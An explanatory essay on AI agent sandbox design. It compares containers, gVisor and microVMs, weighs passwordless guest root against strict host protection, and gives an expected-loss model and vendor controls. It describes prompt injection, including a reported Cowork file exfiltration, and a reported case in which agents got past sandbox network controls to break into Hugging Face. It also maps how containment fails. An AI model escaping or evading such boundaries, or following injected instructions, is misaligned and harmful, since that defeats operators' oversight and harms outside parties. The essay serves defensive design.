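# Protecting the host more strictly than the guest in AI agent sandboxes

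## Guest, host and control plane: the parts of an agent sandbox

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads and edits files, runs programs and checks the results, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or gives up. Operators run those programs in an agent sandbox, an isolated environment, so that a mistake or an attack damages only what is inside. The guest is the virtual machine or container inside the sandbox where the agent's commands run. The host is the machine and system software outside it, and usually runs many guests.

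A common way to design an agent sandbox is to let the agent do almost anything in the guest, even act as its administrator, and to put the strictest protection on the host and on the services that outlive any one guest. Following one job through the sandbox introduces all the parts and makes this design easier to judge.

### One session, from creation to deletion

Suppose a developer asks a hosted agent to fix a failing test in their repository. Several of the steps below come from the documentation for Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's hosted coding agent. The package mirror, log store and backup are examples of equipment that an operator of many guests would usually add.

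The control plane, which acts first, is the software and credentials that create, configure, limit, watch and delete guests. In AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, the central piece is an "execution broker", which picks a fixed image to start from, assigns an identity, attaches file and network rules, sets resource limits, creates the environment, collects the declared outputs, and destroys what it created. The Open Container Initiative's standard for containers requires every configured property to be in place before the user's program starts, and creation must fail if the software cannot apply one of them. Otherwise the operator could get a weaker sandbox than the one ordered without noticing.

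Customers control some of these settings. Anthropic lets users allow or deny network access for a session, store secrets that the session can use but not read, and supply a setup script. Rules on which outside addresses and services a guest may contact are called egress control.

Next, for each cloud session, Anthropic creates the guest, which is an isolated virtual machine, then clones the repository into it and runs the setup commands. The hypervisor is the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host and from each other. The virtual machine boots a kernel, the core of an operating system, which opens files, hands out memory and sends network traffic for every other program. Programs request these services through system calls.

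The setup commands install the libraries the project needs. Installing system software normally takes administrator rights, so in many designs the agent has guest root, which means full administrator rights inside the guest and none on the host. A permissive guest is one where the agent has guest root or can freely get it. The libraries come from a package mirror, the operator's own copy of public software collections. The mirror is a long-lived service, meaning it serves many guests and keeps running after they are deleted.

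While the agent works, the language model only proposes commands, and a program around it carries them out in the guest. A record of what ran goes to a log store outside the guest. When the fix is ready, the agent has to push it to GitHub, which requires the developer's credential. A credential proxy is a service outside the guest that adds secrets to permitted requests so that the guest never holds them. Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials encrypted on its own servers, and its proxy attaches them there. An intruder with guest root could search the whole virtual machine and find no GitHub credential, but could still send requests through the proxy, so it matters a good deal which requests the proxy permits.

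The session produces a branch, which Anthropic has the agent push for the developer to review. The control plane later deletes the guest, but the branch, the logs, the mirror and any copies the operator's backup system has made remain.

### How a guest turns hostile

Nothing in this story needs a villain, but a guest can turn against its host in at least three ways.

The best-known attack is prompt injection. An attacker plants text in a web page, bug report or file, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Another is a malicious package. Installing it can run code with all the guest's rights before the agent runs its intended command. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, lists a variant specific to language models, in which the model makes up a plausible package name and the package available under that name is malware.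 *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party "skills" in February 2026. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that extends agents of the OpenClaw type (general-purpose assistants that run on the user's own machine). Prompt injection has dominated recent research, but Pirch and colleagues regard it as one manifestation of a wider problem.

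The remaining way involves no attacker. An agent pursuing its task may treat the sandbox as an obstacle. Prasakis cites the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the controls that failed were those between the sandbox and other machines. The agents got past them, then out of the local network and onto the internet. Strictly, an escape means gaining access to the host or another guest from inside a guest, but a guest can also do serious harm through its network connection, as the Hugging Face case shows.

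In his threat model, Prasakis treats the agent as fully privileged inside the sandbox and ignores the reason for its hostility. Most designers in this field would probably accept this approach. It is pessimistic, but it means they do not have to predict what a model will do.

### Three ways to keep guest and host apart

A container, the lightest kind of sandbox, is a group of ordinary processes to which the host's kernel gives a restricted view of the system. The kernel gives them their own process numbers and network interfaces, caps their memory and processor time, and can refuse some of their system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper on Amazon's software for small virtual machines, stresses that code in a container calls the host kernel directly. Because guest and host share a kernel, code in the guest can attack the same kernel that enforces its limits.

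An operator can expose less of the kernel by refusing more system calls, but programs that need those calls then break. A trivial Linux application needs 15 distinct system calls, according to counts quoted by Agache and colleagues, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needs 224, plus 52 forms of a catch-all call named ioctl. A coding agent has to compile and install software that nobody listed in advance, so its filter will allow a number much closer to 224 than to 15. According to the documentation of gVisor, Google's open-source sandbox, this leaves the workload "only one system call away from host compromise".

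gVisor itself puts a second kernel in between. From the host's point of view this kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program. From the guest's side it is Linux, because gVisor's developers wrote the Linux system-call interface anew in Go, a language that rules out the commonest class of memory errors. Take a program that asks for its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in its own table and answers, and the host kernel never hears of the request. Other requests do need the host, for instance a read from a file stored there. The Sentry then makes a system call of its own from a short permitted list and passes none of the guest's calls through. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that, except in certain configurations, the Sentry may not open host files or create network sockets. A companion process, the Gofer, manages the guest's files for it.

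Under this arrangement, root in the guest gives an agent little power over the host. In the demonstration *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, gVisor developers Perot and Chen (2026) run an agent as root and say that this gives it no root-like access to the host. They start one container with every Linux privilege enabled, and those privileges also apply only inside the sandbox.

gVisor's developers say that an attacker would have to defeat the Sentry and the host kernel together, and that the two share no code. For attacks through system calls that is a fair description of the design. The same gVisor documentation lists what falls outside it: flaws in the software that starts the sandbox, side channels (leaks through the timing and other physical traces of a shared processor), and anything that the operator allowed the guest to reach. There is also a cost in compatibility. A kernel feature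 that nobody has rewritten for the Sentry is simply missing.

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, designed to start fast and expose little. It gives the guest its own real Linux kernel, and processor features give each virtual machine separate page tables and virtual hardware. As Agache and colleagues describe it, the design gives untrusted code full use of the guest kernel and treats that kernel as untrusted too. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel has not yet gained anything on the host and must next get past the hypervisor. On Linux, the hypervisor consists of KVM, which is part of the host kernel, and a virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates a disk and a network card for the guest.

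Much of the security argument for microVMs concerns the size of the monitor. QEMU, the usual general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker has about 50,000 because it leaves out features such as USB, sound, older PC devices and the ability to move a running machine to another host. It also could not boot Windows without significant changes. Its engineers report less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead per guest, a start in under 125 milliseconds and up to 150 new guests per second on one host. These are Amazon's figures for its own product, with a minimal guest kernel, but they explain why a fresh virtual machine for every agent session is practical. According to Prasakis, the hosted services E2B and Vercel Sandbox and the desktop product Docker Sandboxes all use microVMs.

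A microVM is usually the safest of the three, but hardware virtualization alone does not guarantee that. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, yet the gVisor security model warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure. Code in the host kernel that emulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and a flaw in it is just as bad. Firecracker also relies on the host's Linux kernel for disk access, scheduling and memory. Agache and colleagues accept this dependence, citing a measurement that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code paths. They also judge, from their experience running Firecracker rather than from measurement, that it mostly uses those same paths.

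Before Firecracker, Amazon's Lambda service used plain containers to separate a single customer's functions from each other, but it always ran different customers' functions in different virtual machines.

### What has to work: the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base consists of every component that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it, not that it has been shown to be trustworthy.

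For a container, the set includes the whole host kernel, the control plane and the program that starts containers. AI Engineer cites a 2024 security notice for runc, a widely used program for starting containers, which described flaws that could leave a process in a container with access to the host's files. The flaws were in how runc prepared the container, not in the kernel's restrictions. For a microVM, the set excludes the guest kernel but includes the hypervisor, the host kernel, the firmware, the processor and the control plane. A confidential VM is meant to remove parts of the host from the set too, by having the processor protect the VM's memory from the host as well as from other guests.

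The classic account of what such a base should look like is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Defences of the time kept outsiders away, but the panel's "malicious user" had a legitimate account and could run any code. Pirch and colleagues treat an agent's language model the same way, as an untrusted user whose actions something else must mediate.

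Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Because it has to check every access, any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to be tamper-proof and small as well.

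The report applies this to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with this memory check switched off. The hardware therefore failed as a monitor because it did not check every access, and GCOS III failed because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson adds that several test attacks on the system had succeeded.

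Agache and colleagues put KVM at 120,000 lines of code. KVM and Firecracker together come to about 170,000, including some tests, and the host also runs the rest of its Linux kernel. Lines of modern code and instructions of 1972 are different units, but a line usually stands for several instructions, so the panel is unlikely to have accepted a microVM host as "small enough". The host is small only compared with the alternatives, which is one reason operators also lock down the monitor process.

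Anderson also saw two ways to build a secure system. One was a single new operating system for everybody. The other was a small control program that gave each user a separate virtual machine, running whatever operating system the user liked. IBM's CP-67 and VM/370 were early examples of this second approach, and the permissive guest descends from it.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles that security engineers still quote. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They reason that a flaw opening an unwanted path causes no trouble in normal use, so only close inspection will find it, and close inspection is feasible only for small designs. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage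 from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Least common mechanism, a less famous principle, means minimising what many users share and depend on, since each shared part is a possible path between them.

### The principle, and three tests for applying it

Protecting the host more strictly than the guest means assuming that the guest may become wholly hostile. The agent can have any rights inside the guest that help with the work, up to guest root. Every mechanism that limits the guest, every secret worth stealing, and every record or service that others rely on should stay outside the guest, with the strictest protection and the fewest privileges.

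Read literally, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege conflicts with making an agent an administrator inside the guest when it only needs to edit one file. The counterargument is that the privileges that matter are those over things outside the guest, because everything inside it is a disposable copy. People disagree about whether this argument is good enough.

Putting the limits outside is much less disputed, and there is evidence that limits kept inside are weak. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input, which left the enforcement exposed to the agent it was meant to restrict. Written security guidance for the model was also weak in their analysis, because only the model applies it and later text can override it. The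 study did not cover hosted coding agents, whose operators control the environment more tightly.

A part of the sandbox belongs in the permissive class only if the operator can rebuild it from a clean image, no other guests depend on it, and it doesn't enforce a rule on the guest. All other parts belong in the strict class.

| Part of the session | Rebuild from a clean image? | Other guests depend on it? | Enforces a rule on the guest? | Class |
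|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's files and installed packages | Yes | No | No | Permissive |
| Working copy of the repository | Yes, up to the last push | No | No | Permissive |
| Guest kernel in a microVM | Yes | No | None that the host relies on | Permissive |
| gVisor's Sentry | Yes | No | Yes | Strict |
| Host kernel, including the shared kernel of a container | Yes, but every guest on the machine must stop | Yes | Yes | Strict |
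| Hypervisor | Program yes; KVM only with the host kernel | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Control plane | Software yes, keys and records no | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Egress control | Yes | Usually | Yes | Strict |
| Credential proxy | Software yes, secrets no | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Package mirror | Mostly, by downloading again | Yes | Sometimes | Strict |
| Log store | No | No | No | Strict |
| Backup | No | Often | No | Strict |
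| The clean image itself | No | Yes | No | Strict |

Each question identifies a component that the others miss. The Sentry serves one guest and disappears with it, so it belongs in the strict class only because it is an enforcer. The log store enforces nothing and no guest needs it, but it belongs there because nobody can recreate a record of past events, and an intruder would have a strong reason to alter that record. The package mirror belongs there because, if one guest could change what it hands out, every later guest would install the result.

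Whether the kernel that runs the agent's commands belongs to the guest or the host depends on the sandbox technology. In a microVM, the commands call a guest kernel that the operator can throw away. In a plain container, they call the host's own kernel, which needs the strictest protection, so the operator can't treat the two as separate parts. Protecting the host more strictly than the guest therefore works much better as a principle for microVMs and gVisor than for containers.

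The table also assumes that the parts stay separated as designed, but a single connection can undo that separation. AI Engineer describes the most common case, which involves the container software Docker. Docker receives commands through a control socket, and a privileged Docker service will attach the host's entire file system to a container at a client's request. An operator who passes that socket into a guest gives it part of the control plane, and the guest can then reach the host without exploiting a kernel flaw. Perot and Chen also pass a Docker socket to one of their agents so that it can start containers for its own code. However, their Docker service runs inside a separate gVisor sandbox, so the socket gives the agent control of another disposable guest instead of the host.

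## The case for a permissive guest behind a strictly protected host

The fullest defence of guest root comes from Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that is older than coding agents. It divides a user's work among virtual machines, called qubes, so that a malicious attachment opened in one has no direct way to reach the bank details in another. The Xen hypervisor keeps the qubes apart, and a privileged virtual machine named dom0 manages them. Together, Xen and dom0 act as the host. In most qubes, any program running under the ordinary user account can become root without a password, which alarms many people who know Linux. Joanna Rutkowska, the project's founder, expected this reaction and began a comment in the relevant configuration file by asking, on the reader's behalf, whether she had lost her mind.

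### The Qubes OS argument

Qubes OS's *Passwordless root access in qubes* reproduces the comment. Her reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. The user account can already reach all the user's data in the qube, so an attacker who controls that account gains no data by becoming root.
2. Changes to the system files vanish when the qube restarts, so root does not help an attacker plant anything lasting there.
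3. A flaw in Xen or dom0 that let a guest break out would be fatal, whatever rights in the guest the attack needed.
4. Anyone who could find and exploit such a flaw could very probably also find a way to become root in the guest, because Linux has a long history of flaws that allow it.
5. Free root is convenient, especially for installing updates.

An attacker who controls the user account and doesn't need to leave the qube gains very little from root, because the data is already within reach and changes to the system files don't persist. An attacker who wants to reach the host needs a flaw in Xen or dom0, and Rutkowska thinks a root password in the guest would not stop anyone able to exploit one. The password therefore inconveniences the user without improving security.

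"Fatal" in the third premise describes how bad an escape would be, but a password in the guest could still be worth having if it made escapes rarer. Only the fourth premise rules that out, and it is the one that critics dispute. To support her confidence in Xen, Rutkowska said that as of 2016 researchers had publicly disclosed only three flaws that a guest could exploit against it. In *WTF?! Passwordless Root Access in VMs?*, a discussion on the Qubes forum, one participant put the 2021 figure at 41. That figure was from memory and included flaws exploitable only in theory, most of which, the participant said, did not affect Qubes.

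The Qubes OS developers say they still agree with the core of the comment. They make an exception for minimal templates, stripped-down system images for advanced users, which leave out the package that grants passwordless root. Other users may remove it too.

The argument supports a narrower claim than "root in a virtual machine is harmless". Its defenders on the forum exempt standalone qubes, where the second premise fails because system changes persist after a restart. They also exempt templates, the system images from which other qubes start. Templates belong in the strict class, like any clean image.

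Qubes also allows passwordless root in dom0. Its developers reason that the user account in dom0 already controls every qube, so a password would protect nothing further. Qubes therefore protects the host mainly by keeping guests' code out of dom0, rather than by restricting accounts inside it.

Rented cloud servers are an older and much larger precedent. A customer who rents a virtual machine normally gets administrator rights in it, and the provider relies on the hypervisor to protect its own systems and its other customers. A participant in the forum discussion quoted default settings from Microsoft Azure, Amazon EC2 and Google Cloud that let the standard user become root without a password, and asked why the internet was not full of compromised cloud machines if this was so dangerous. The apparent lack of compromised machines is weak evidence, since nobody in the discussion counted them.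 But the business model is decent evidence that a provider can tolerate giving strangers root access if it keeps its hypervisor secure.

A coding agent fits some of the Qubes premises better than a human user does. It usually does all its work under one account, so that account can reach nearly everything of value in the guest. An agent also has a stronger need for root without a password. If installing a compiler required one, a person could type it, but an unattended agent would have to wait for someone or know the password itself, which would make the password pointless. The premise about restarts applies only if the operator actually discards the guest.

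### Docker Sandboxes: full rights inside, a short list of exits

Docker applies the same reasoning in Docker Sandboxes, which runs each coding agent in a microVM on the developer's computer. The agent has an ordinary account but can use sudo to run commands as root. Docker's *Isolation layers* identifies the hypervisor boundary, rather than privilege separation inside the VM, as the isolation control.

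Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) is an essay by a "Docker Captain", the company's title for expert users. The writer found root access inside a running sandbox and assumed it was a mistake, reasoning that nobody gives root to untrusted code. The writer later decided the design was right because it limits where the agent's actions can have consequences without restricting the actions themselves. An agent has legitimate reasons to install packages and build containers, none of which require access to the host laptop.

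Letting an agent build containers is awkward because it requires a Docker Engine, the privileged service behind Docker's control socket, and the host's own Engine is too dangerous to share. Docker therefore puts a private Engine inside each microVM, which holds the agent's containers and images until the user deletes the sandbox. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) describes this as treating the agent like a human developer, who also needs a complete working environment. The user sets file access, network rules and secrets before the agent starts, and software outside the agent enforces them. Docker rejects letting a language model decide its own security limits.

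How much protection this gives depends on what crosses the boundary, and Docker publishes a list. One entry involves an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a language model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Another involves an SSH agent, a program unrelated to AI agents that holds a user's private keys for logging in to other machines and signs requests with them. The clipboard entry comes from Docker's description of its isolation layers.

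| Channel | Into the guest | Out of the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace (the project folder) | Direct mount: the real folder, with write access. Clone mode: a read-only view, from which the agent works on a private copy. Mountless: nothing | Direct mount: every change, immediately. Clone mode: only what the user later fetches |
| Credentials | No secret values, unless the user puts them there | Requests to which a proxy on the host adds the secret |
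| Network | Replies to permitted connections | TCP connections to allowed destinations, through the host's proxy |
| Shared skills | Skills from a store on the host, read-only by default | Changes to the store, if the sandbox has write access |
| MCP gateway | Results from registered tools | Calls to those tools, some of which run on the host |
| SSH agent | Signatures, never the private keys | Requests to sign or authenticate |
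| Clipboard | Images, if the user opts in | Text |

As Docker describes these channels, a process with root gets no more access through them than one without. The host decides what to mount, which connections to permit and when to add a secret. In clone mode, for example, Docker says that even an agent with full root in the VM cannot alter a tracked file in the developer's repository. It can still read everything in that folder, including password files the developer never committed. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, no policy can give a sandbox the host's Docker Engine, host files outside the shared folders, or a direct network connection to another sandbox.

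The best argument for the product's permissive guest is that, if every exit is guarded from outside, guest root gives the agent more freedom to work without giving it another exit. The guards still have to let useful things through, and a direct-mounted workspace or a writable skills store can carry a harmful file out of the guest without any escape. A software team at the University of Cambridge that uses the product makes the suitably modest claim that running an agent in a sandbox contains the damage, if the host is the concern, and narrows the ways data can leave the machine.

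Docker Sandboxes also departs from Qubes on the second premise, because packages, images and configuration changes persist when the user stops and restarts a sandbox. Only deleting the sandbox clears them. An intruder with root could therefore change system files, and the changes would survive a restart. Persistence saves the developer from repeating the setup every day, but the Qubes argument then applies in full only to users who delete their sandboxes often. Docker's remedy for a misbehaving agent is to delete the sandbox and start again, which works if someone notices the misbehaviour.

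The Docker Captain's trial largely supported Docker's claim that its microVMs involve no trade-off in speed or compatibility, but it did find a compatibility problem. One build took 1 minute 44 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28 seconds in the sandbox, a difference the writer attributes to ordinary variation. A software library that assumed a different memory page size failed on the sandbox's kernel, and the cause took half an hour to find. The writer also warns that start-up time adds up for anyone creating dozens of sandboxes a minute.

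### Approval prompts and the price of friction

The main alternative to containing an agent is to have a person approve its actions. Docker says that coding agents need "clear isolation boundaries, not a stream of permission prompts". This claim is partly about people's attention, and Anthropic has published relevant figures.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The company's engineers believe people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more prompts. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

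An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and they weren't working on their own code. These conditions might have made them more or less careful.

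The same post reports a 97% approval rate among real users. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people seem able to review an agent's work when the question is large enough to be worth reading. The prompts were switched off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. If such a session runs on a developer's own machine without a sandbox, nothing restricts the agent's access to the files.

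Anthropic published these numbers in support of its own automated checker, which approves or blocks each command. They are strong evidence against manual approval, but they don't show that a permissive virtual machine is the best replacement. An operator could also use the checker and a permissive virtual machine together.

In Anthropic's internal usage, permission prompts fell by 84% once Claude Code had a sandbox. That sandbox uses features of the host's operating system to let the agent write inside the workspace and block network access by default. It has no virtual machine and no guest root. The result therefore supports replacing prompts with a boundary, but it isn't direct evidence about how many rights the agent should have inside that boundary. Guest root would probably remove some of the remaining interruptions, since the agent could install system software without asking permission,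 but the 84% figure doesn't measure that effect.

Anthropic concludes that, in general, a tight perimeter allows looser oversight. Its desktop product Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. Of the six main isolation mechanisms around that machine, two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent became root. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal because it relies on the outer layers. It therefore planned for an agent with root access even though it did not grant that access.

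Usability also matters because people avoid a sandbox that gets in their way, and an unused sandbox protects nobody. Docker's engineers give this as a reason for making their sandbox start quickly. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of the 68 agent users, 26 (38.2%) were running a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

The 33 people with experience of a sandbox complained most about having to set everything up from scratch (8 people), getting networking to work (8) and sharing files with the host (7). Six of the seven who had given up said the security benefit was not worth the effort. These complaints fit the argument fairly well, particularly the one about setup, since a restricted guest can only make setup harder. The answers from the 35 people who had never used a sandbox fit it less well. They could give several reasons,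 and only 4 had looked into a sandbox and found it too difficult, while 21 said they had never considered one, which a more permissive guest will not change.

The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He treats the answers as anecdotal and thinks real adoption is probably well below 38.2%. He designed the survey to guide his own product and did not ask about guest root.

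### A worked example of expected loss

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In its experience, better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. A simple formula makes the division between guest and host explicit:

Loss per session = g × (Lg + e × Lh)

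Here g is the chance that a session turns hostile, Lg is the loss inside the guest when it does, e is the chance that a hostile session reaches the host, and Lh is the additional loss if that happens. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose g is 1%, Lg is $50, e is 0.00001 (one hostile session in 100,000) and Lh is $5 million. The guest term, g × Lg, and the host term, g × e × Lh, are then each $0.50 per session. If e rises to 0.001, the host term rises to $50 and the guest term stays at $0.50.

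| Illustrative case | e | Lg | Lh | Guest term | Host term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server, strong boundary | 0.00001 | $50 | $5 million | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Shared server, weaker boundary | 0.001 | $50 | $5 million | $0.50 | $50 |
| One developer's laptop, weaker boundary | 0.001 | $50 | $50,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Shared server, valuable data in the guest | 0.00001 | $20,000 | $5 million | $200 | $0.50 |

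The two terms are equal when e = Lg / Lh, which is one in 100,000 for a $50 guest and a $5 million host. Above that rate, most of the expected loss comes from the host, even though the host is almost always safe.

On the shared server with the weaker boundary, cutting e to a tenth saves $45 per session, while making the guest completely harmless, even if it were possible, would save only 50 cents. On the server with the strong boundary, another tenfold cut in e saves only 45 cents, so the guest deserves about as much attention as the host. Under the formula, the operator should therefore spend on the host first, until e has fallen to around Lg / Lh.

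Lowering g reduces both terms by the same proportion, so filters against prompt injection and better-behaved models are worthwhile in every row but do not change the balance between guest and host. If g fell to a tenth while Lh grew tenfold, roughly the trend that Anthropic describes, the guest term in the first row would shrink to 5 cents and the host term would stay at 50. That is a reason to expect the host to matter more over time. A more capable model might also be better at escaping, which would raise e.

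The formula also applies to the decision about guest root. Suppose that withholding root adds one minute of developer time per session, which costs $1 at $60 an hour. With the strong boundary, the entire expected loss is $1, so withholding root would have to prevent all harm just to break even. With the weaker boundary, it would break even by lowering e by only 2%.

The Qubes argument depends on its fourth premise, that an attacker who can break the hypervisor can also become root. The formula shows that this premise must be almost exactly right if the boundary is weak, but can be fairly inaccurate without changing the decision if the boundary is strong, because little of the loss then depends on it. A permissive guest is therefore easiest to justify when operators have already secured the host, and it is not a good reason to leave the host unsecured.

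These results depend on the $50 figure for the guest, which assumes that the guest holds only a disposable copy of the work and no secrets, and that egress control keeps the agent from doing much harm elsewhere. If the guest contains a customer database or unpublished source code, the last row of the table is more accurate, and the operator should focus first on what the guest contains and where it can send data. Damage to outsiders through the network, as in the Hugging Face case, also counts toward Lg, and a perfect hypervisor would not reduce it.

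The formula also gives an average loss, while actual losses would vary widely from year to year. An operator with a million sessions a year would have 10,000 hostile ones and, at e = 0.00001, one escape every ten years on average. The expected loss would be $500,000 a year, but the operator would lose nothing in most years and $5 million in a year with an escape, which a small company might not survive. Escapes would probably also come in clusters, because someone with a working attack on the hypervisor can use it on every host that runs the same version until the operator repairs the flaw.

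The least certain number is e, which is too small to estimate reliably from experience. By a standard statistical rule, an operator who has seen no escapes in n hostile sessions can be 95% confident only that e is below about 3/n. Showing that e is under 0.00001 would take about 300,000 hostile sessions without an escape, or 30 million sessions in all if 1% turn hostile. Even then, the result would describe only past attackers and models. An operator who cannot establish e can still reduce Lh by running fewer guests on each host and keeping credentials and other customers' data off the machine.

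## The case for restricting the guest as well

Real guests are often worth much more than the $50 in the worked example. They may contain unpublished source code, login tokens for other services, or a user's documents, and an attacker can steal these without escaping the guest.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* provides good evidence for restricting the guest as well. It covers six months of tests by the chipmaker's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found the same weaknesses: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run any code, nothing limited its outgoing connections, and it could read secrets stored as plain text. None of these involves an escape from the sandbox. The testers found access tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables. In some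 cases, limits on outgoing connections stopped the testers from connecting to the guest directly, but the agent could still read the secrets and revealed them in the chat. The post does not give the number of agents with each weakness, and most of those tested were chat assistants, not coding agents.

A defender of the permissive guest could fairly answer that those secrets should never have been in the guest, but an operator can't keep the work itself out, because an agent can't fix code that it can't read. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to send other files from the user's workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the egress control didn't stop the transfer because it checked only the destination, and Cowork has to be able to contact Anthropic.

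Rutkowska's first premise, that the user account can already reach all the data, applies to a guest that isn't divided into separate accounts. An operator who restricts the guest tries to make that premise false by giving the agent one account and keeping the credentials, the monitoring software and any other projects under accounts that the agent can't read or control. Root access in the guest would remove that separation, so withholding root has some value once the separate accounts exist.

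A guest's contents can also become more valuable over time. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which its Red Team published in January 2026, warns that long-running sandboxes collect cached credentials, generated scripts and code from earlier projects. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. Otherwise, a guest worth $50 can gradually come to be worth $20,000, like the one in the last row of the worked example. In that case, withholding root at $1 per session would pay for itself by preventing only 0.5% of the $200 expected loss.

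### NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace

NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace is a reference design for other companies to build from. It moves agents off employees' laptops and gives each employee a persistent virtual machine that the company manages.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* divides the work into two phases, the first of which secures the perimeter. Employees enter through the company's single sign-on (one login for all its services), the network blocks every destination the company has not approved, and a person must approve any change to another system before the agent makes it. Phase II adds controls inside the virtual machine. The agent runs in another sandbox, NVIDIA's OpenShell, under a policy that the company signs centrally, and a credential proxy holds the agent's secrets.

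This leaves the agent with far fewer rights than it has in Docker Sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, it can write only to its own home folder, and it can't ask for a new sandbox, a different policy or access to another host. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox runs AI agents as unprivileged processes* (2026) adds that OpenShell doesn't run the agent as root, offers no sudo command and filters system calls. The page's claim that this leaves "no path to privilege escalation" is too strong, because a flaw in the guest's kernel could provide one, and NVIDIA plans for this possibility in its own threat model.

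That threat model appears in NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, which treats the guest's operating system as "partially trusted". The operator hardens, patches and monitors it, but does not assume that it is unbreakable. The design then sets out which protections remain at each level of compromise:

| What the attacker has achieved | What still protects the system in Phase I | What Phase II adds |
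|---|---|---|
| Misled the agent, for example by prompt injection | Network allowlist; human review of changes to other systems; audit log | A sandbox that denies by default; credential proxy; a policy check on every call |
| Exploited a program in the agent's process, without administrator rights | Limits on processes in the workspace; network allowlist | Tighter limits on processes and system calls; secrets still held by the proxy |
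| Gained root in the guest | Alarms at the perimeter for unusual traffic or management requests; a kill switch; a rebuild from a clean image; withdrawal of the user's login; comparison of logs across all workspaces | Signed policy that resists tampering; secrets out of reach, if the operator hosts the proxy and the model connection suitably; logs from the points where traffic crosses the boundary |
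| Compromised the hypervisor or control plane | Nothing in this design: the infrastructure provider is responsible | Nothing further |

The first two rows list many preventive measures, many of them inside the guest. In the root row, most of the Phase I entries deal with detecting the intrusion and recovering from it. The kill switch stops the virtual machine and ends the user's session, and a rebuild removes whatever the intruder changed in the operating system. The root row omits the network allowlist, but the allowlist should still work because the platform enforces it outside the virtual machine.

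Two of the Phase II protections seem to work against root only under certain conditions. NVIDIA mentions hosting the credential proxy outside the virtual machine only for its regulated-industries profile. A proxy that runs inside the machine can hide secrets from an unprivileged agent, but probably not from root. The signature on the policy stops an intruder from rewriting the rules, but someone with root might be able to disable the program that applies them.

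The last row leaves the hypervisor to the infrastructure provider, so this design can't replace a strong host. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* makes the virtual machine a precondition for all the controls in both phases, because code that broke out of a container could evade them. NVIDIA and Docker therefore agree that an agent needs a virtual machine around it, but disagree about how much freedom the agent should have inside.

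### Which controls NVIDIA's Red Team requires

The Red Team's January guidance ranks the controls differently. It is mainly about coding agents that run with a developer's own permissions, and it makes three controls mandatory:

- **Limit network connections to known destinations.** This makes it harder to send stolen data out or to control the machine from a distance.
- **Block writes outside the workspace.** Some files elsewhere run automatically, and others determine where a program sends its data.
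- **Block writes to agents' configuration files, including those in the workspace.** Tools outside the sandbox may later run what these files specify. Only the user should edit them, by hand, and the agent should have no way to request an exception.

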